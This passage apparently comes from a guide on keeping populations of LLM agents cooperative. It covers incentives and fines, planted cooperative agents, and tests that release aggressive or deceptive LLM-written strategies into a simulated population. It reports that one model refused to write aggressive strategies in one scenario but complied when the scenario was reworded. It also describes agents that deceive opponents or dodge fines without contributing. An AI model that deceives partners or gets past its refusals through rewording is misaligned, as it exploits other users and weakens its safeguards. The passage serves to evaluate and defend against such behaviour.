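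Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. The evidence is weaker than the gap between the reasoning models and the others suggests, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than reasoning. The three versions of o3-mini are a cleaner comparison, and their contributions rose with reasoning effort. But the high-effort version was run only once, and it had more free riders than the other two. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so a designer would have to repeat the test on current ones.

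Punishment was expensive. GPT-4o-mini's contributions would have earned each agent about 49 tokens a round without sanctions, but punishment cut this to 41.4. GPT-4o contributed less, hardly punished anyone and earned more. The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed 63% of their tokens and still earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards did not change the group's total earnings, since one agent gains what another spends. The success of the conventional models is therefore poor evidence that sanctions work, because these models may have been inclined to contribute anyway.

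Giving one agent sole power to fine settles who punishes, but that agent may set the fines badly. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports 4,320 games in which an LLM leader could fine the other four members of its group. In the simplest version, groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 83 points a round when the leader was told only to maximise its own payoff, and 66 when it was told to put the group's earnings first. Full cooperation without fines would have earned 125 on average, and full defection 50. A leader told to favour the group can therefore still set fines badly, and a program can calculate them more reliably than an LLM.

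### Planting agents that cooperate

An operator can add agents with fixed behaviour instead of changing payoffs directly. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) modelled people playing alongside two kinds of AI agent. In each encounter, a player can pay c to give its partner b. "Samaritan" agents help everyone, while "Discriminatory" agents help only those who help. The people copy randomly chosen peers, which may be AI agents, under the Fermi rule.

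Samaritans give b to cooperators and defectors alike, so a cooperator still earns c less than a defector. They can promote cooperation only by being copied, which works when payoffs have little influence on whom agents copy. With c = 1, a defector that looks at a cooperator copies it 48% of the time when β = 0.1, but less than 1% of the time when β = 5.

Discriminatory agents do change payoffs. If they make up a share α of a large population, a cooperator receives αb more from them than a defector does. Cooperating therefore pays if

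α × b > c

This is Hamilton's rule with the planted share in place of relatedness. For the sales agents with b = 5 and c = 2, planted agents would have to make up 40% of the population.

In a very large population, the equations of Booker and colleagues imply that Samaritans bring everyone else to cooperate once their share exceeds 1 − e^(−βc). With c = 1 and b = 2, the planted shares needed are:

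| Strength of selection | Samaritan | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 63% | 50% |
| β = 5 | 99% | 50% |

In simulations with 100 people, Samaritans again worked better under weak selection and Discriminatory agents worked better under strong selection. The main model assumes that Discriminatory agents always recognise a cooperator. If they help cooperators with probability 0.9 and defectors with probability 0.1, the difference shrinks to 0.8, and the share needed rises from 50% to 62.5%.

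Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, varied who controls the planted agents. They evolved 1,024 players in groups of five for 10,000 generations, and replaced a share ρ of each player's partners with AI agents. Without AI agents, cooperation evolved only when the pot was multiplied by at least five, which is enough for a contributor to get its own unit back.

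Agents that always cooperated did not lower this threshold, because they benefited defectors just as much. Letting players control the agents didn't lower it either. Players evolved to make the agents cooperate while they themselves defected. Only agents that mimicked the player lowered the threshold. In a group of n, a player who contributes then also causes ρ(n − 1) mimics to contribute on average, so contributing pays if

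k ≥ n ÷ (ρ(n − 1) + 1)

In groups of 5, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of a player's partners are mimics, and to 1.67 when half are. When k = 2, the share of mimics must be at least a third in groups of 4 and at least 49% in groups of 64.

Unconditional cooperators helped in one study but not the other because the copying rules differed. People in Booker and colleagues' model can copy the AI agents, but Hintze and Adami's players descend only from other players, so they can't copy the AI agents. An operator who copies agents strictly by payoff should therefore expect little benefit from planting unconditional cooperators.

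Mimicry has practical limits too. The agents in the simulation knew exactly how likely the player was to cooperate, whereas a real agent would have to infer this from earlier rounds. The simulation also left out the agents' own earnings. In practice, the operator has to cover their losses and exempt them from selection, which could otherwise eliminate them as it could any other altruists.

### Signs that an incentive is failing

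Cooperation that depends on an incentive ends when the incentive does, as it did among the foraging robots once the researchers stopped rewarding each robot for its own work. An operator can test for this dependence by suspending the incentive in a separate copy of the population, but the test must run long enough for defectors to spread. With β = 1 and k = 2, defectors take about 19 rounds of imitation to grow from 1% to half of the population in groups of 4, and about 10 rounds in groups of 64, so cooperation would still appear stable after three or four rounds.

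Another sign is that agents punish cooperators. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, let agents running on six sizes of Qwen 2.5 pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. This option lowered the agents' contributions in the last round by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it had raised people's by about 12 tokens out of 20.

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, while the largest model mostly targeted low contributors. Retaliation doesn't explain this, because punished agents were no more likely to punish in the next round. Teo treats the pattern as tentative, since it changed with the wording of the prompt. An assessor can check any population for this pattern by plotting the fines each agent received against its contributions, where fines should fall as contributions rise.

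Agents may also learn to avoid fines without contributing more. In some of Baltaji and Varshney's games, GPT-5.6 Luna agents that contributed nothing escaped most of the fines. Publishing everyone's past contributions and fines did not reliably help and usually reduced the group's earnings further when one member never contributed.

A falling number of fines is therefore ambiguous, and the operator needs a measure that doesn't depend on the detector, such as the size of the pot in the public goods game. If the records show 60 cooperators in a group of 64 but the doubled pot holds only 80 units, only 40 agents contributed. The operator can also set a larger fine to allow for missed defections. In groups of 4, a fine of 0.7 deters a variant only if the operator catches it at least 71% of the time, while a fine of 2 deters variants caught just over a quarter of the time.

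## Testing the population with aggressive variants

A designer who has chosen objectives, a copying rule and incentives still doesn't know how they will hold up against agents built to exploit them. One way to find out is to release aggressive variants into a test copy of the population and see whether they spread. A basic test has five steps:

1. Have the model that will run the agents write several dozen aggressive strategies, and the same number of cooperative and neutral ones. Check that the aggressive ones really do defect more.
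2. Start some populations with a single aggressive agent and others with an aggressive majority.
3. Run each mixture with and without errors, using the rate at which the real agents' actions go wrong.
4. Apply the copying rule that the real population will face, and repeat each run several hundred times.
5. Compare how often the aggressive type takes over with its share at the start.

The last step is necessary because a type with no advantage takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. An aggressive type that wins 60% of runs sounds dangerous, but if it started with eight agents out of twelve, it did slightly worse than luck alone would predict (67%). If the starting share is p and there are n runs, results within about

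2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

of p could be due to chance. From a 67% start, that is 9 percentage points for 100 runs and 4 points for 500.

### Strategies written by LLMs

Willis and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2025. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each for each of three prompts. The plain prompt described the game, and the scenario prompt described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation. With the refinement prompt, the model criticised and rewrote the strategy it had produced from the plain prompt.

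Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the scenario involved academic researchers hiding their findings, but complied when the scenario was set in commercial engineering instead. A designer shouldn't treat such a refusal as evidence of safety, because someone else may find wording that gets the model to comply.

Twelve agents then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. For each match, each agent drew one of its type's 25 strategies. The Moran process copied and removed agents until one type remained. Populations started with either four agents of each type or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other types. Each condition had 100 runs.

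ChatGPT-4o's plain strategies show why a test needs both small and large aggressive shares. These are their average payoffs per round:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

A lone aggressive agent among eleven cooperators would average 2.09, while the cooperators average 2.87, so it would probably die out. But in a population with eight aggressive agents, all three types average 1.94, so aggression has no advantage or disadvantage. It won 66% of those runs, almost exactly its starting share. With nine or more, aggression has the advantage. A designer who tested only a lone aggressor would miss that advantage. A population can become mostly aggressive without an invasion, for instance if a model update changes every agent at once.

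### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test on four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, with 500 runs per condition. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table gives the percentage of runs that each type won from an equal start without errors, and the percentage that the aggressive type won in the other conditions:

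| Model and prompt | Equal start: aggressive / cooperative / neutral | Equal start, errors: aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive: aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, errors: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 2 / 49 / 49 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scenario | 5 / 48 / 47 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 23 / 39 / 38 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 2 / 49 / 48 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
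| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 24 / 47 / 30 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refined | 21 / 47 / 32 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 14 / 42 / 45 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scenario | 19 / 43 / 38 | 36 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, refined | 27 / 40 / 33 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, plain | 2 / 53 / 45 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, scenario | 12 / 45 / 43 | 31 | 46 | 66 |
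| GPT-5.4 Mini, refined | 4 / 70 / 26 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

In runs with equal starting shares and no errors, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. This count is weak evidence about cooperation, because cooperative and neutral strategies often behave almost identically, and chance then decides which wins. Cooperative strategies led neutral ones by clearly more than chance would explain in only three of the ten combinations. The stronger result is that aggressive strategies won at most 27% of runs in any combination, below their 33% starting share.

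With eight aggressive agents and no errors, aggression in every combination won less than 67% of runs, its starting share of the population, although a win rate of 65% is too close to 67% to show a disadvantage. With errors, it won 52–77% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two combinations above 67%, but the results include three (77%, 73% and 70%). The 70% could be due to chance. In most combinations, errors removed much of the aggressive majority's disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

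Errors also increased aggressive wins from an equal start in all 12 combinations. Errors start cycles of retaliation between reciprocal strategies, and Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also hide aggression, because an agent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. A 10% error rate is high, since at least one of the two moves goes wrong in 19% of rounds. Designers should measure their own agents' error rate instead of assuming 10%.

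Neither study started with fewer than four aggressive agents, so neither directly tested whether a rare aggressor can invade. Judging by Zúñiga Bolívar's payoffs, a rare aggressor has no advantage when there are no errors, because aggressive agents in all 12 combinations earn less from cooperators than cooperators earn from each other. The gap is smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with refinement, where aggressive agents earn 2.82 and cooperators earn 3.00. Errors can shrink the gap further. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refined strategies in the 2025 study, the payoffs with errors were 2.02 and 2.05.

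The same check can be applied to a lone cooperator among aggressive agents. In three combinations, two of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cooperator would earn less than the aggressive agents, so cooperation couldn't easily recover. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the scenario prompt, a cooperator earns 0.99 from aggressive agents, which earn 1.29 from each other. Aggressive agents also won more often from a majority start in this combination than in any other, with and without errors.

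The results don't isolate the effect of the company that made the model. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so differences in coding skill may have contributed. Google's two models also differed considerably from each other. Zúñiga Bolívar corrected the first version of the paper because two sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75 each. After the correction, cooperation won most often in ten combinations rather than nine. An assessor should count the strategies in each set before running any selection.

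### Why refinement makes aggression more effective

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy raised the aggressive type's average payoff relative to the cooperative type's for all four newer models. The ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.45 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Refined aggressive strategies do better mainly because they are less aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plain aggressive strategies defected against each other in almost every round and earned 1.00, while its refined ones earned 2.43 from each other, which requires considerable cooperation. The difference in cooperation rates between Claude's cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 56 percentage points to 16 after refinement.

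Refining Claude's cooperative strategies made aggression harder to displace. In a population that started with eight aggressive agents, the plain cooperative strategies earned 66% more than the aggressive ones, but the refined ones earned only 11% more. With refinement, aggressive wins from that starting population rose from 12% to 59%.

ChatGPT-4o's figure fell instead, from 66% to 49%. Its plain aggressive strategies were already competitive in an aggressive majority. Refinement raised their payoff against each other from 1.81 to 2.20, but it raised cooperators' payoff against them much more, from 1.55 to 2.53. Making a strategy more effective therefore doesn't always make it more likely to take over, because its rivals may benefit more from the change.

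The number of aggressive wins can also mislead, because agents may earn much more after refined aggressive strategies take over than after plain ones do. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they earn 2.43 per round under refined strategies and 1.00 under plain ones. An assessor should report what agents earn at the end of each run as well as which type won.

### Deceivers and plain profit-seekers

Aggressive strategies are only one kind of threat. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested agents that write programs to play for them and can read the program their opponent used last time. All ran on the model Kimi K2. One type was told to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, another to use deception where it helped, and a third only to maximise its payoff.

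Every pair of types played ten series of matches, with new programs for each match. The researchers then put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics. The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever its opponent takes a coin of the player's colour.

| Game | Result of selection |
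|---|---|
| Coin Game | Plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Either cooperative or deceptive agents took over, depending on the starting mixture |

The variant that won the Coin Game simply pursued profit, so a test that used only deceptive agents would have missed it. Designers should therefore include profit-seeking variants, which ordinary customers are also the most likely to create. The prisoner's dilemma result is another reason to start from several mixtures. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in that game because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, whereas the Coin Game requires planning movements. They used only one model and two-player games, and replicator dynamics leaves out chance and new variants.

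They also tested whether LLMs can screen programs by reading them. The models had to predict whether each of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. That is useful for a first look, but running the program gives an assessor a more certain answer.

### Unfamiliar partners

The aggressive variants in these tests came from the same models as the agents they faced. After release, agents will also meet partners that nobody on the design team has seen. Melting Pot, a collection of game-like worlds, tests how groups of agents handle unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 scenarios, each of which mixes the agents under test with others that researchers trained separately. *Melting Pot 2.0*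 (2022) explains that the agents under test already know the world, so only their partners are new to them.

In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to stay cooperative when a few strangers arrive. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' habits. Resident mode resembles an invasion test, except that agents that earn more are not copied. It therefore measures whether strangers damage the group, but a designer has to add selection to see whether the strangers would spread.

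*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports a competition on 51 scenarios that entrants had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing agents, but the winning entry used rules written by hand for each world. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao et al., 2025) reanalysed the results and found that the top entries did especially well where scenarios demanded little cooperation, while some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that agents cooperate. The score also counts only what the tested agents earn, so an assessor should record the earnings of the strangers they play with too, in case the tested agents did well by exploiting them.

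The Concordia contest applied the idea to LLM agents that talk to each other. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explicitly connect resident mode with resistance to invasion. The scenarios included haggling over prices, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Entrants designed how an agent remembers and reasons, and every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B.

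The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scenarios that required agents to discourage antisocial behaviour were among the hardest, and the lowest-scoring agents were typically weak at this. Several entrants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios than in the final, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to the practice ones. A firm that keeps adjusting its agents against one set of aggressive variants can have the same problem, so it should keep some variants back for the final test.

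Gemma 2 is far behind current models, but stronger models have not solved the problem. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents were willing to cooperate in Melting Pot's orchard game but not good at it. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. The agents couldn't communicate and had five trials in the same world to discover hidden rules, such as which tools remove which kind of waste.

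In Harvest, every team of five identical agents eventually used up the apples. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both Harvest and Cleanup, and only it and GPT-6-Sol clearly outperformed a script that eats apples as fast as it can. In Cleanup, learning the rules often improved results, but fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, one cooperative agent kept the water clean enough for apples to grow, but earned less as a result. In Harvest, it couldn't save the orchard, because its restraint left more apples for the others to take. An operator who copied the highest earners would soon lose the agent that the Cleanup team depended on. The ranking of models is uncertain because each game had only three sets of hidden rules. But the teams of identical agents failed even without aggressive variants. A designer should therefore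 run the population without aggressors first, to be able to tell how much of the damage they caused.

### Agents that don't adjust

An agent can also pass because it cooperates by the same amount in every situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested five models for this in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120, they have a probability p of losing everything they kept.

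A player that pays an equal share of the target keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average at risk p, which is more than 20 whenever p is below 1/2. Agents that respond to the stakes should therefore pay nothing at low risk and about 20 at high risk. Four of the five models paid about 20 at every risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid far more. When there was no risk, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing.

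When the researchers asked them separately, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually knew which choice paid better, but their payments hardly changed. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered reduced Claude's average payment at zero risk from 20.9 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Tests should therefore use the instructions that the agents will have after release.

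The researchers also paired each model with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the equal share. With partners that never contributed, Qwen3-235B still contributed 12 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach. An aggressive partner can exploit such habits with a simple strategy.

One unreliable partner could also make a group fail when the other members paid only their share. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude agents, which paid slightly more than their share, did much better with the same partner.

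Selection favoured different models depending on the size of the test population. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least to a group always earns the most in it. At a risk of 90%, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with random groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight agents. An assessor who tests a single group to save money could therefore pick the wrong model.

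### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test shows only that the population can resist the variants tested. Running selection 500 times with the same 25 aggressive strategies reduces the effect of chance on the results for those strategies, but it doesn't show what a different 25 would do. Drawing a strategy at random for each match also dilutes the effect of the most dangerous one, which plays only 4% of its type's matches. A designer should generate several sets of strategies and also test each of the most successful aggressive ones as a separate variant that uses it in every match.

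Results from pairs don't carry over to large groups. In the simulation of 512 users, Selfish strategies spread when the assistants played in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues also ran a check that takes less compute, mixing the two kinds of strategy without selection, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The most relevant size is the largest group the agents will meet in practice.

A pass also says little about the next model. These are the percentages of runs that aggression won from a start of eight in twelve, without errors, for older models in the 2025 study and newer ones from the same companies:

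| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o → GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 → 22 | 36 → 12 |
| Scenario | 35 → 46 | 41 → 32 |
| Refined | 49 → 28 | 50 → 59 |

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the plain prompt's results changed by far more than chance would explain. A designer who had tested only the plain prompt would have concluded that newer models are safer, but the results from the other two prompts don't consistently support that.

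### When to repeat the test

The designer should repeat the full test after changing the model, standing instructions, tools, payoffs or copying rule, and when agents start to meet in larger groups or make more errors. If an unfamiliar kind of exploitation appears in the live population, the designer should add that variant to the set and repeat the full test, checking the new variant both when it is rare and when it is in the majority.

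Partners change even when a firm's own agents don't, and the OpenRouter data suggest they do so within months. Between full tests, the designer can have the current agents play a few hundred matches against the newest models and recalculate the payoffs. If a rare aggressor's earnings approach what cooperators earn from each other, the designer should run the full test again.
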